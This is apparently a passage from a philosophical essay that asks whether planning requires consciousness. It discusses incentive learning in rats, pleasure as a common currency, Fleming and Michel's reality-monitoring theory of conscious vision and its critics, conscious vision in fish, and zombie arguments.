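Dickinson, who developed the devaluation test with Adams, and the psychologist Bernard Balleine made the most detailed case for premise C. They wanted to know how a rat finds out what an outcome is now worth.

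In one of their experiments, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and the chain. Sugar water is the better choice for a thirsty animal, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats had received sugar water and pellets while thirsty in earlier sessions, before the cage contained a lever or a chain. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* reports that when these rats were thirsty again, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Their earlier drinks could not have strengthened a habit of pressing, because there was no lever to press at the time. They must have learned that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty, and later combined this with what they knew about the lever.

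Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. It also happens with hunger. Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, describe a 1992 study in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for foods that were new to them. When he made some of the rats hungry, they pressed no more than the others, unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. According to Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats that learn to press a lever while hungry don't slow down when they are full until they have eaten the food on a full stomach. Experimenters have found the same pattern with taste aversions, drug states, warmth and sex. Paul and Mendl wrote that nobody had yet replicated these experiments in another species, but *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) reports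 incentive learning in mice, with groups of five to 11 animals.

Dickinson and Balleine explain the results with hedonic interface theory, which proposes that conscious feeling passes information from an older system to a more recently evolved cognitive one. The older system responds directly to the body's needs. The cognitive system represents what each action leads to, but has no direct information about thirst or what would relieve it. When a thirsty rat drinks sugar water, the older system produces a pleasant feeling, which the rat consciously experiences along with the taste. The cognitive system can then give sugar water a high value and use this value to choose actions.

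Dickinson illustrated the theory with a story from a holiday in Sicily. He ate some watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and when he put some in his mouth he gagged. He had acquired an aversion to watermelon overnight, but it didn't affect his plan until he encountered the fruit again.

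This may have advantages, though it seems an inefficient way to build an animal. In a passage quoted in *An Interface Problem*, Dickinson and Balleine write that incentive learning frees goal-directed actions from "the tyranny of primary motivation". If an animal's every action depended directly on its strongest need, it could hardly pursue a goal for long.

### Pleasure as a common currency

Dickinson and Balleine's theory is mainly about how an animal learns what things are worth, while the physiologist Michel Cabanac was more interested in how it compares them. In 1992 he pointed out that physiologists had no common measure for the strength of hunger, thirst and the need for warmth, although animals must constantly choose between them. He proposed that pleasure is this common currency, and that animals and people resolve conflicts between needs by maximising it. On his account, a rat that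 puts up with the cold to reach tastier food is accepting the discomfort of the cold in exchange for the pleasure of the food.

Cabanac measured people's pleasure by asking them to rate it, and animals' pleasure by their choices. If we infer that a rat enjoys the food more than it dislikes the cold because it went out for the food, we can't also use that choice as evidence that pleasure made it go. People's ratings avoid this circularity, and could show that people choose what they expect to feel best, but not that they need the feelings to choose.

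Other theorists have since included the common currency in their accounts of how consciousness evolved. *Consciousness at sea* (2025) quotes the philosopher Walter Veit, who thinks that valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience, evolved to reflect how much each available action would contribute to survival and reproduction. The philosopher Jonathan Birch compares a valenced experience to a command to get more or less of it. In the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Cochrane argues that pleasant and unpleasant experience largely settles the competition between motivations, partly by directing attention, which brings the most pressing goals into consciousness.

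The biologist Bjørn Grinde takes a similar view but doesn't treat feeling as the only way to make complex decisions. In *Consciousness: A Strategy for Behavioral Decisions* (2022), he suggests that consciousness may have evolved so that animals could use feelings as a common currency for evaluating their options. He considers this the most flexible method but also the one that requires the most resources, which would explain why even human brains use it selectively. He thinks unconscious processes can also produce highly complex behaviour, and he restricts consciousness to reptiles, birds and mammals. In his view, a honeybee therefore needs no experience to perform the dance that signals the direction and distance of food to other bees.

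Klein and Barron reach the opposite conclusion about bees. They think that an insect's brain combines information from its senses, bodily needs and memories in a common framework to estimate the value of its actions. This framework represents the world from the insect's own position and in relation to its needs, and they take these features to be the basis of subjective experience. But they say that they assume, rather than try to prove, that activity in structures of this kind is sufficient for consciousness. Grinde could accept their whole account of how a bee decides and still deny that she feels anything. Showing that an animal weighs different kinds of goals therefore doesn't establish that it has feelings, even if people use feelings to do this.

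### Where reasons run out

Another defence of premise C starts from a regress. Suppose a reasoning system works out that hunting would bring food. This gives it a reason to hunt only if it wants food. It may want food in order to stay alive, but then it needs a reason to stay alive. A system that can only reason will never find anything worth doing, because each reason depends on another. Something must matter to it without further argument, and according to this version of the value argument, feelings are what matter in this way. For example, people in severe pain don't need to be persuaded that it is bad.

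Defenders of the argument consider three alternatives to feelings. The planner might receive a signal that its water reserves are at 3%, but this information would move it only if it already cared about water. The brain might contain a fixed weight for each need, but if the weights determined what the animal did, there would be nothing left to plan. Or the brain might have one overall goal, such as leaving as many descendants as possible, but evolution could hardly have installed this because an animal cannot observe how well it is meeting that goal. Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The value of consciousness* that organisms must rely on approximate signals of their evolutionary fitness because they cannot detect it directly, and propose that feelings originally evolved to provide those signals. The awfulness of an injury both indicates that the animal's present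 state is bad and motivates the animal to change it.

The regress argument confuses what justifies an action with what causes it. A chess program has no reason to value checkmate, but it doesn't stall, because its programmers built it to choose the moves with the highest scores. A planner likewise needs some values that it didn't derive from other values, and these must be connected to its behaviour, but they don't need to be justified. Programmers gave the chess program its goal, whereas evolution could only give animals a collection of separate drives. This is a good reason to expect an animal's values to be numerous and sometimes in conflict, but not to expect them to be felt.

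Feelings also face a version of the same regress, since one can ask why a planner should care that something hurts. If pain simply moves the planner to act, an unfelt signal that did the same would stop the regress equally well. Another answer is that pain is bad in itself. This may well be true, but it is a claim about what the planner ought to care about, not about how its brain selects an action.

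Pain asymbolia may provide better evidence. People with this rare condition can feel and locate an injury, but they say it doesn't bother them, and they don't try to protect themselves even when the injury could do lasting damage. Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that the unpleasantness of pain is what makes people care about avoiding harm. But the condition usually results from damage to brain areas that process affect, and the same damage could remove both the unpleasantness and the mechanism that gives harm a negative value. Block found the same weakness in Searle's argument about epileptic drivers.

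Moncoucy and colleagues' theory is about what feelings do for humans and perhaps for other animals. They don't claim that planning in principle requires feeling. They accept that other creatures might carry out the same functions without experience, but only if those creatures had a different evolutionary history or were imaginary.

### Ranking without feeling

Premise C is much less plausible as a claim about every possible planner. The navigation system in an electric car can combine minutes, tolls and electricity into a single score and choose the route that scores best. When the battery is low, it gives a charging station a higher value and may recommend a long detour to reach one. It ranks outcomes of different kinds, and its ranking reflects the car's present needs. If it can do this without feeling anything, premise C is false.

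A simple model can also reproduce incentive learning. Suppose that a rat stores a separate value for each outcome under each need, and updates it whenever it comes into contact with the outcome:

R(o, n) ← R(o, n) + α(h − R(o, n))

R(o, n) is the stored value of outcome o under need n, α is again the learning rate, and h is a signal that depends on how well the outcome meets the need. Suppose a rat has eaten pellets and drunk sugar water only while hungry and has stored a value of 6 for each. When it first becomes thirsty, it has not yet learned any values under thirst, so it still uses 6 for both and has no reason to prefer the lever. It then tastes each while thirsty. If h is 10 for sugar water and 2 for pellets, and α is 0.5, the stored values under thirst become 8 and 4, so the rat now prefers the lever.

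The signal h must carry information from the body to the system that stores the values, but nothing in the rule requires the rat to feel it. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) likewise treats things that are good or bad for survival as positive or negative numbers, some of which depend on the animal's motivational state. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) describes incentive learning as a way to inform a model-based system about an outcome's true value to the body. In rats, h may be a feeling. But the experiments only show that a rat must come into contact with an outcome, so Dickinson and Balleine need some other reason to think that the contact must be conscious. Burton and Balleine still give emotional responses a central role in incentive learning, but they leave open how motivation relates to conscious states.

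Contact with the outcome isn't always necessary either. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge gave rats a mouthful of intensely salty water whenever a small metal rod came out of the wall. The rats had never lacked salt, and they soon learned to avoid the rod. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with chemicals that cause a powerful craving for salt. The next time the rod appeared, the rats ran to it and gnawed it, although they had never tasted salt while craving it.

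Dickinson and Balleine can reply that running to the rod is a Pavlovian response, and that their theory allows needs to influence such responses directly. Balleine saw something similar in his experiments. To get food, his rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap. Rats trained hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full but seldom opened the flap, while rats trained full pressed the lever slowly when they were hungry but often opened the flap. The same rat seemed to value the food differently depending on how close the food was.

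*Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* suggests an explanation based on timing. It proposes that inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to needs, and that other parts of the brain send them predictions of upcoming events. Predictions of a specific bodily event, such as the taste of salt, fade quickly if the event is more than a few seconds or steps away. The rod stayed out for eight seconds and the salt water followed at once, so the rats' inborn circuits received the prediction they needed. A rat at the lever still had to walk to the food and open the flap, so it had to rely on what had been rewarding before. This account needs further testing, but it explains, without appealing to consciousness, why thirst affects some actions and not others.

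### Pleasure that people don't notice

If affect can influence people's choices without being felt, premise C is doubtful even as a claim about humans. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, distinguish basic "liking" reactions, which need not be conscious, from pleasure in the ordinary sense, which other brain mechanisms may construct from these reactions.

In 2005, Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger tested whether unconscious affect can change what people do. They showed participants a series of faces and asked whether each was male or female. Just before each one, a happy, neutral or angry face appeared for about 16 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice. Afterwards, participants could pour themselves a fruit drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. In a second experiment, thirsty people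 who had sipped the drink were willing to pay about twice as much for it after happy faces. The hidden faces did not detectably change how people said they felt.

This is some of the best-known evidence that value can change without a matching change in feeling, but it isn't conclusive. The groups were small, the effect depended on thirst, and subliminal priming studies in general have a mixed replication record. People may also have had slight or brief feelings that they didn't report. In *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), including Winkielman, warn that it can be hard to rule out consciousness even in healthy adults looking at simple stimuli. They treat feeling as one of five components of emotion, along with thinking, readiness to act, expression and bodily changes. These components usually occur together but are only loosely coordinated, so one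 could in principle influence a choice without the others.

The experiment also didn't require much planning. The participants could see and taste the drink in front of them, and the hidden faces at most changed how attractive it was. To challenge premise C more directly, an experimenter would have to show that unconscious affect can determine which of several absent outcomes a person works towards.

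Evidence about taste raises a different problem for the idea that animals learn what things are worth through pleasure. If an animal learns that a new flavour is nourishing only by coming to enjoy it more, its enjoyment should increase about as much as its motivation to seek the flavour. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* reports that pleasure changes much less than "wanting", a separate process that attracts animals to rewards. Pleasure may therefore contribute to what the planning system learns about value, but it doesn't seem to account for all of it.

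### Past pleasures and imagined ones

If Dickinson and Balleine are right, a rat can learn what sugar water is worth only by consciously enjoying it. That enjoyment comes from a drink the rat has already had. When it later chooses the lever, it could use the stored value without feeling anything about the drink to come. Premise 3 is that the planner experiences the possible states it is considering, and a past pleasure doesn't make a representation of the future conscious.

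The rats' failures suggest that they didn't plan by imagining how outcomes would feel. If a thirsty rat could imagine how refreshing sugar water would feel, it wouldn't have to try some first. But it may have imagined the drink inaccurately, perhaps as it tasted when the rat was hungry. Dickinson's walk raises the same difficulty. He planned his trip to the stalls while his body was averse to watermelon, yet the thought of the fruit didn't make him sick. Perhaps he looked forward to it with pleasure, but his story makes just as much sense if he simply remembered that watermelon was good for thirst.

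People have feelings about imagined events. The thought of an exam can make a student's stomach turn, and this may affect what she does that evening. Such feelings could help her compare options, especially if she has never faced the choice before. But a representation of a feeling needn't be felt. Moncoucy and colleagues point out that people often pursue experiences for their own sake, as when they go bungee jumping for the thrill. A customer who compares two jumps online is comparing experiences, and she may pick the higher one without feeling any thrill at the time.

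The argument from value might work better as an explanation of why consciousness evolved. A commentary published in June 2026 offers such an explanation in response to the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Matthias Michel, who link the evolution of conscious vision to planning. It objects that their theory leaves out phenomenal experience and suggests that consciousness evolved to attach subjective value to things, so that organisms would care about what they sense and act on it. This suggestion faces a similar objection, because a brain could attach values to things without experiencing them. It also makes planning less important to consciousness, since an animal could care about the food or the predator in front of it without considering what might happen next.

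## Whether planning needs consciousness to keep the imagined apart from the real

An animal that imagines a predator behind a tree should take care, but it shouldn't run as if it had seen one. If its brain uses the same system to perceive the world and to simulate it, it needs some way to tell signals from the world apart from those it generates itself. Psychologists call this reality monitoring. Fleming and Michel argue that conscious vision evolved along with reality monitoring, in animals that could see far enough to make planning worthwhile. Thirty-four commentaries on their theory appeared in June 2026, together with their response.

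### Seeing further on land

The theory builds on a hypothesis of the engineer and neuroscientist Malcolm MacIver. Water scatters and absorbs light, so fish can't see very far. A beam of bluish light loses 63% of its strength within 24 metres in clear ocean water and two to seven metres in coastal or fresh water, compared with more than 25 kilometres in air. A fish typically notices a predator only when the predator is one or two body lengths away, and by then the only useful response is a fast, reflexive escape.

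When vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago, they could see about a hundred times as far as before, and so take in roughly a million times as much space. *A short natural history of mental time travels* describes MacIver's suggestion that some fish came ashore because they could see insects there that had no experience of vertebrate hunters. An animal that sees a predator in the distance has time to consider what to do. *From water to land* suggests that encounters between predators and prey changed from quick reactions into contests that required planning, which may have led to more complex brains.

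If animals need consciousness to plan, surroundings that reward planning will also favour consciousness. MacIver and Dombeck, in *No consciousness without continents*, credit Fleming and Michel with a testable thesis about why planning would need consciousness. On this view, land offers so many possible futures that an animal has to separate the real from the hypothetical to survive there.

Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, tested the part of the hypothesis that concerns planning. They simulated a prey animal that had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 squares and reach safety before a predator caught it. The predator moved one and a half times as fast as the prey on average, chasing it on three-quarters of its moves and otherwise moving more or less at random.

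Some of the prey were planners. Before each move, they simulated sequences of their own moves and the predator's, up to 5,000 states. This let them look about six moves ahead, although safety was at least 14 moves away. They had an accurate map and knew how the predator chose its moves, but had to guess where it was when they couldn't see it. Other prey followed habits. They picked a path that had brought a planner to safety before and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did. Each time a path led to safety, they became more likely to pick it again.

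In the simulated open water, the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Prey that saw further survived more often and gained more from planning. But the habit-followers did about as well as the best planners, because keeping to the edges was nearly always the best strategy.

Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles and let the prey see as far as the obstacles allowed. They tried 200 random layouts with ten levels of clutter. In nearly empty or very cluttered layouts, planners and habit-followers again survived about equally often. In moderately cluttered ones, planners did significantly better. They hid behind obstacles and used them to divert the predator, while habit-followers couldn't adjust when the predator moved unexpectedly. Planners lost this advantage if they could see no more than five squares ahead. Planning therefore helped most in patchy surroundings with long views,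 which Mugan and MacIver compare to savanna and to the Okavango Delta in Botswana.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to habit. An ordinary habit learner could learn to go left when the predator is on its right, but Mugan and MacIver used a more rigid kind of habit to isolate the effect of acting out a learned sequence. Part of the planners' advantage may therefore come from responding to the predator at all. A real animal, however, could hardly learn the right response to every position by trial and error, since many of the errors would be fatal.

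The predator in these simulations waits while the prey thinks, so a planner never runs out of time. Short-sighted planners do badly because they often don't know where the predator is. The simulations therefore don't show that fish have no time to plan, which is what Fleming and Michel cite them for. Mugan and MacIver suspect that planning first evolved in slower situations, for example in animals finding their way around a new territory by smell. If so, long-range vision may have given planning a new use without being the reason it evolved.

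### How long it takes to see something

Fleming and Michel begin their own argument with the speed of conscious vision. Signals from the eye take about 50 milliseconds to reach the primary visual cortex, and most researchers agree that people don't consciously see anything for at least 120 milliseconds. According to one theory, experience begins within 150 milliseconds, when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, but global workspace theorists put it at about 350 milliseconds, when the workspace broadcasts the information.

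Fleming and Michel avoid relying on any of these theories by using postdictive effects, in which a later event changes how people see an earlier one. Their main example starts with two short vertical bars, one above the other and slightly to one side. These bars are the first in a stream of similar pairs that moves across a screen. People can tell which way the first pair was offset with 75% accuracy, but if a later pair has the opposite offset, the two offsets cancel out and accuracy falls to chance. This happens even when people know about the effect and try to concentrate on the first pair.

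| What people see first | What happens later | Longest delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brief target | A surrounding mask appears | About 70 ms in a typical case | The target becomes invisible |
| Two segments of a straight line | A rectangle appears between them | 200 ms | The segments look out of line |
| Two pairs of bars with opposite offsets | A magnetic pulse reaches the visual cortex | 350 ms | The balance between the offsets changes |
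| A faint striped patch | A cue draws attention to its position | 400 ms | People see the patch more easily |
| A stream of bars with one offset | A pair with the opposite offset appears | 450 ms | Neither offset is visible |

Fleming and Michel reason that if people were already conscious of the first offset, the later pair would come too late to change what they saw. They conclude that conscious perception generally takes at least 350 milliseconds, and 450 in the most extreme cases.

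Fleming and Michel argue that the time at which an experience occurs can differ from the time it represents. They are answering the objection that conscious experience can't lag far behind events, because a batter seems to see the ball arriving as he swings, even though a baseball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches him in about 375 milliseconds. His experience may come late and still represent the swing and the ball's arrival as simultaneous, in which case he wouldn't notice a delay.

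If conscious vision is this slow, it can't guide the fastest reactions. People can move their eyes towards a picture of an animal in less than 150 milliseconds, and Fleming and Michel think that unconscious visual information controls such movements. Planning often allows more time. While an animal watches a distant predator, its brain can combine several hundred milliseconds of evidence into a stable model of the scene. It then has time to simulate what might happen next, since a burst of replay takes less than 200 milliseconds.

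They also argue that people need to be conscious of sensory information to use it in model-based control. In one experiment, GY, a patient with blindsight, had to report the opposite of a pattern's position, saying "down" if it was up. He did this easily in the normal part of his visual field, but in the blind part he tended to name the actual position, more often as the pattern became stronger. The result shows that a signal can affect a person's answers without being available for flexible use. But reversing an answer doesn't require looking ahead. Block's point about blindsight also applies, since GY lacked both access to the pattern and experience of it.

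### Tagging the present as real

The discussion so far connects conscious vision with planning but doesn't explain why they should go together. Fleming and Michel's explanation starts from the risk of confusing simulation with perception. If a woman walking past a fence imagines an aggressive dog jumping over it, the thought should make her move away from the fence, but it shouldn't make her see a dog in mid-air.

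They propose that the brain has a monitoring system that assesses the signals in its sensory areas and tags some of them as reliable reflections of the current world. The tagged signals shape the person's beliefs and provide the starting point for planning. According to the theory, they are also the signals that the person consciously experiences. Signals that the brain uses for prediction, memory or simulation can exist in the same areas without becoming conscious, because the monitor has not tagged them.

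The monitor would also help an animal decide when to stop looking, which Fleming and Michel call Hamlet's problem in perception. A fish with a predator beside it must act at once, but an animal that can see far could keep collecting evidence until it was too late. The monitor could compare the strength of a signal with the surrounding noise and fix an interpretation once it was reliable enough. Fleming and Michel therefore expect the brain to combine evidence for longer when conditions are poor, and replay to begin only when an animal is confident about what it sees.

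Some evidence supports this part of the theory. When people could decide how much visual evidence to collect, those who were better at judging their own accuracy tended to stop at a more suitable point. Confidence apparently helps control how long people look, but this doesn't show that confidence makes what they see conscious.

Peters, in *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness*, questions whether the monitor has to settle on a single interpretation. Mistaking a shadow for a predator may do an animal little harm, while the opposite mistake could kill it. The animal might therefore do better to maintain both interpretations, or to switch rapidly between them. Peters points out that people could still experience one stable scene if their brains expected the world to change slowly.

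The usual thesis, assumed in the three-step argument, is that a planner experiences the possible states she compares. Fleming and Michel instead think she experiences the present state from which she plans, and they predict that the simulations are largely unconscious. The driver would consciously see the barrier, but her brain could simulate the available roads without her experiencing any of them. If they are right, premise 3 is false, at least for fast simulations of this kind.

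Fleming and Michel find the prediction plausible because replay is brief and conscious simulations would constantly compete with perception. They treat conscious imagery as an exception, in which the monitor tags a simulation as real and other information then corrects the first impression. Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, reject the prediction because they doubt that unconscious model-based planning exists.

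Planning could be evidence of consciousness even if the simulations themselves are unconscious. Fleming and Michel argue that an animal that planned by running simulations in its visual system would need a monitor to distinguish them from perception, and would therefore have conscious vision. Their argument doesn't extend to every planner, though. A satellite navigation unit can store current traffic reports in one part of its memory and candidate routes in another, so it can distinguish them by location without inspecting the signals themselves. Brains have a harder time making this distinction because they reuse sensory areas for simulation. The argument therefore supports, at most, the claim that planning requires consciousness in humans.

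A person can experience both what is real and what she imagines without confusing them, because the monitor could tag simulations as imaginary without keeping them unconscious. Someone who pictures a new sofa in her living room, for example, knows that it isn't there yet. Fleming and Michel therefore need a separate reason to think that brains usually keep simulations unconscious, and the speed of replay is a better reason than the need for reality monitoring.

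### Is conscious vision really slow?

The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that postdiction doesn't show that consciousness is slow. He thinks Fleming and Michel wrongly assume that people become conscious of a target at a single speed, and that the brain finishes processing it at a single moment. People detect motion faster than they identify features, for example. Phillips suggests that conscious perception may begin quickly but be incomplete at first, and that the brain then adds to and revises it. A person might briefly see the first offset and then lose it when the opposite one arrives.

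Fleming and Michel discuss a similar possibility, that people experience the first stimulus but can't access it by the time they have to report it. They object that one could say the same about ordinary masking, where researchers generally accept that people don't see the target. The participants are paying full attention and have nothing else to do, so it would be odd if they kept failing to access something they had experienced.

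Phillips replies that people may both experience the target and have access to it, but only briefly. He cites masking experiments by Joel Lachter and Frank Durgin in which participants detected targets much better when they answered quickly than when they answered slowly. The information seems to have been available at first and then disappeared. Fleming and Michel could say that unconscious perception produced the quick answers. But Phillips thinks they can't assume this, because it is disputed whether unconscious perception guides fast actions.

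Another experiment was less decisive than Fleming and Michel hoped. Nelson Cowan and Evan Greenspahn showed people a target on the left of a screen and then, 100 milliseconds later, on the right, which made it appear to move across. On half the trials the second target also appeared on the left, so nobody could anticipate the movement. Some participants had to respond when the target passed the middle, others when it reached the end. Fleming and Michel argue that people should have responded faster to the end if they first saw the target there and only afterwards filled in the movement. They responded equally fast to both.

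Phillips answers that the brain may register the second target and the fact of movement at the same time, and work out the path later. People told to watch the middle could then respond to the movement alone. Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams, in *On the speed of conscious perception*, add that some theories of fast perception predict equal response times anyway. In these theories, the brain continually updates its estimates of both the present and the recent past, so when the second target appears, the brain revises its estimate of where the target was a moment earlier.

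Turner and colleagues think that Fleming and Michel confuse the period over which the brain combines evidence with the time at which a person becomes conscious. Two people could process the bars in the same way and give the same answers, even if one experienced the early estimates and the other only the final one, so behaviour alone can't distinguish these cases. Turner and colleagues hope that brain recordings eventually will, and mention evidence that the brain can take about 450 milliseconds to settle on which speech sound it has heard. This might favour a slow theory, at least for speech.

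I find no way for the present evidence to decide between these accounts.

 

In *Conscious vision*, De Jong accepts that the move to land changed the timing of conscious vision, but thinks Fleming and Michel describe experience too much like a series of separate snapshots.

The theory depends less on the delay in conscious perception than the long discussion of it suggests, because an animal would have to keep its simulations apart from its perceptions even if it became conscious of things within a tenth of a second. But if conscious vision is fast, it could guide quick reactions as well as plans. It might then also benefit animals that mostly react, which would weaken the case against conscious vision in fish.

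### Fish and spiders

Fleming and Michel infer that most aquatic animals have no conscious vision, because animals that can't see far have no need for it. The inference relies partly on the claim that fish have too little time to plan. Allen argues in *Fish see further than you might think* that the things that matter to fish lie outside the 450-millisecond window, so reality monitoring probably evolved well before vertebrates moved onto land.

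How long a fish has to escape a predator depends on how far away it notices it. A predator swimming at two metres a second covers 90 centimetres in 450 milliseconds. A ten-centimetre fish that notices it at two body lengths has only a tenth of a second to escape, but one that notices it from three metres away has a second and a half. Mugan and MacIver themselves say that aquatic animals have to decide on the order of a second. If a fish had a full second, and took 450 milliseconds to see the predator and 200 to replay an escape route, it would still have about a third of a second left, which is tight but not obviously too little.

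Escaping from predators is also only part of a fish's life. Browning and Veit, in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, point out that animals make many slower decisions, such as when to move to another feeding place or where to shelter. Many sharks stalk or ambush their prey, and could use conscious vision to do so. Fish also hear, smell and detect vibrations, and some sense electric fields. These senses can reach much further underwater than vision. Browning and Veit argue that if a long sensory range leads to planning and reality monitoring, fish could have developed both without seeing far. Jablonka and Englander, in *Conscious vision in fish*, go further and conclude from fish cognition and evolution that most fish probably do see consciously.

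Fleming and Michel allow for exceptions. Whales and dolphins use long-range echolocation, archerfish shoot at insects above the surface, and tide-pool gobies can learn the layout of nearby pools well enough to jump between them. They also suggest that coral reefs might favour planning, although Mugan and MacIver found no significant advantage for planners in layouts resembling reefs. Fleming and Michel leave open whether a fish could consciously feel pain while its vision remained unconscious. In their response to the commentaries, they maintain that the range of an animal's senses strongly constrains theories of visual consciousness.

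Their conclusion about fish is still stronger than their evidence. An animal might have conscious vision without needing it to plan, either because it serves another purpose or because it results from how the animal's brain processes images. In *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, Mazor warns that claims about experience in other beings are often untestable, which makes it easy to produce theories that support what people already do. Because people kill fish in enormous numbers, a theory on which most fish lack conscious vision deserves particular care.

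Land animals are also a problem for the theory. Suddendorf and Redshaw note in *Peeking ahead in space and time* that planning and reality monitoring develop relatively late in children, and that not all land animals have these abilities. If conscious vision required them in their full form, very young children wouldn't consciously see anything. Fleming and Michel presumably have a simpler, automatic kind of monitoring in mind, but they need to explain how to recognise it in an animal that can't report what it sees.

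Jumping spiders, which took winding walkways to their prey in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, are another awkward case. One of the commentaries argues that if such spiders act on representations they formed elsewhere, they should depend on reality monitoring and therefore be conscious. It also questions whether this follows, and whether anyone could know what kind of consciousness the spiders had.

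Fleming and Michel could accept that these spiders are conscious, since good eyesight and apparent planning are what their theory emphasises. Or they could deny that the spiders need a monitor. If a spider selects its route just by following rules for moving its eyes, it may never run a simulation in its visual system, and so would have nothing to confuse with perception. To choose between these answers, researchers would have to find out how the spider's brain stores and uses the route.

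### Conscious plans and unconscious monitors

MacIver and Dombeck welcome much of the theory but object that it leaves conscious planning unexplained. They point out that people sometimes think consciously about what they are going to do, and they consider this important for humans and perhaps for other animals. The driver might spend several seconds at the barrier thinking that the car park will be full and that the ring road would be safer. If the function of consciousness is to mark what is real now, it is unclear why she would be conscious of either thought.

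Fleming and Michel distinguish the rapid simulation their theory covers from slow, effortful deliberation. This makes the theory more plausible, because few people would claim to experience every burst of replay. But it also limits what the theory can contribute to the dispute over premise 3. Someone who thinks that deliberate planning requires conscious thoughts about the future can accept everything Fleming and Michel say about fast simulation. The driver's thought about the car park need not involve her visual system, and a theory of conscious vision can't settle whether she has to experience that thought.

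Herzog and Doerig object more generally, in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, that a system could plan, monitor reality and decide when to stop collecting evidence without being conscious. If so, they argue, consciousness might contribute nothing to these functions. They helped discover the 450-millisecond effect with the moving bars, so their objection doesn't come from hostility to the evidence for slow perception.

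A robot could do the monitoring by labelling each image in its memory "camera" or "prediction" and letting only the "camera" images change its record of where things are. If it lost the labels, it could estimate them from how detailed and stable each image was, which is closer to what Fleming and Michel think brains do. This description gives us no reason to expect the robot to experience the images from its camera.

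Fleming and Michel argue that the connection best explains several features of conscious perception. People tend to believe what they consciously see, even when they know it is an illusion, while patients with blindsight don't insist on what their unconscious vision represents. People can also judge how confident they are in what they consciously see, and they experience one coherent scene although their sensory areas represent many things at once. A monitor that selects reliable signals and passes them on for belief and planning would explain all of these features.

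However, these are mostly facts about what people can do with the information, so they support a link between reality monitoring and access consciousness. One commentator finds Fleming and Michel's account of the function plausible but objects that it doesn't explain phenomenal consciousness. A brain can mark information as special in many ways, and the commentator sees no explanation in the theory for why this mark should come with experience.

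## Whether the same planning could go on without experience

Herzog and Doerig's objection to the reality-monitoring theory applies to almost any proposal about what consciousness is for, since a critic can always ask why a brain couldn't do the same job without experiencing anything. *Pondering “consciousness”* (2025) raises this objection to the whole volume on the evolution of consciousness that Fitch, Allen and Roskies edited. It argues that studies of what organisms can do, and of what their brains do at the time, don't explain why the organisms need to feel anything. But the objection is an argument against premise 3 only if there is some reason to think that planning without experience is possible.

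### Conscious inessentialism

The philosopher Owen Flanagan called the critic's position conscious inessentialism, the view that any intelligent activity could in principle go on without consciousness, even if people do it consciously. In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (1995), Flanagan and Polger defend this view and use it to criticise theories of why consciousness evolved. According to one of these theories, which resembles the workspace argument, the brain does many things at once, so a single conscious stream gives its control centre only the information it needs. Flanagan and Polger reply that this may be a good design, but it doesn't explain why the information that reaches the control centre is conscious. They make the same point about learning and flexibility, since computers can learn without awareness and people sometimes do too.

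If conscious inessentialism is true, flexible planning is possible in principle without experience. But Flanagan added that consciousness could be inessential to intelligent life in general and still be essential to our kind. He and Polger suspect that in humans, consciousness helps with learning and strongly influences higher-level thought. They describe their stories about unconscious creatures as accounts of how we might have worked, not of how we do work.

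### Planners with nobody home

The best-known argument for planning without experience uses zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experience. A zombie driver would stop at the barrier, turn round and take the ring road. If a passenger asked why, the driver would say she had thought of the full car park.

The philosopher Todd Moody objected that we could recognise a planet of zombies, because its inhabitants would never invent words for experiences they didn't have. Flanagan and Polger answer that zombies might invent the words for other reasons. Zombies who kept bumping into trees might need a warning to make others turn their eyes towards an obstacle, and might come to call this "seeing". If their speech centres were active while they recharged at night, they might call their reports of this activity "dreams". Similarly, they could learn to say "I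 imagined that the car park was full" whenever an internal prediction changed their plans. A planner's remarks about imagined futures therefore don't prove that it experiences them.

The philosopher David Chalmers is the leading defender of the zombie argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* gives the argument's simplest form: we can conceive of zombies, and anything we can conceive of is possible, so zombies are possible.

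Zombies are conceivable, in the strict sense used here, if reasoning alone can't rule them out. Chalmers supports the claim that they are by imagining that tiny people disable someone's brain and take over its work, each using a phone to send and receive the signals of one neuron. He only needs to show that this system could conceivably lack consciousness, not that it would. If that is conceivable for a system of tiny people, he sees no reason why it shouldn't be for a system of neurons.

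Dennett thinks that people who claim to conceive of zombies haven't imagined them in enough detail. In his view, consciousness is a huge collection of informational capacities, and a zombie would have all of them. Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. A person who knows no chemistry can conceive of water that isn't H₂O, but if water is H₂O, no such water is possible. Experience might be identical to a brain process in the same way.

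The philosopher Keith Frankish and others turned the zombie argument against its supporters by describing anti-zombies, which are physical duplicates of us that are conscious because of the physical facts alone. Anti-zombies seem no harder to imagine than zombies, but the two can't both be possible, because the physical facts that make an anti-zombie conscious would make a zombie conscious too. Chalmers therefore has to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable.

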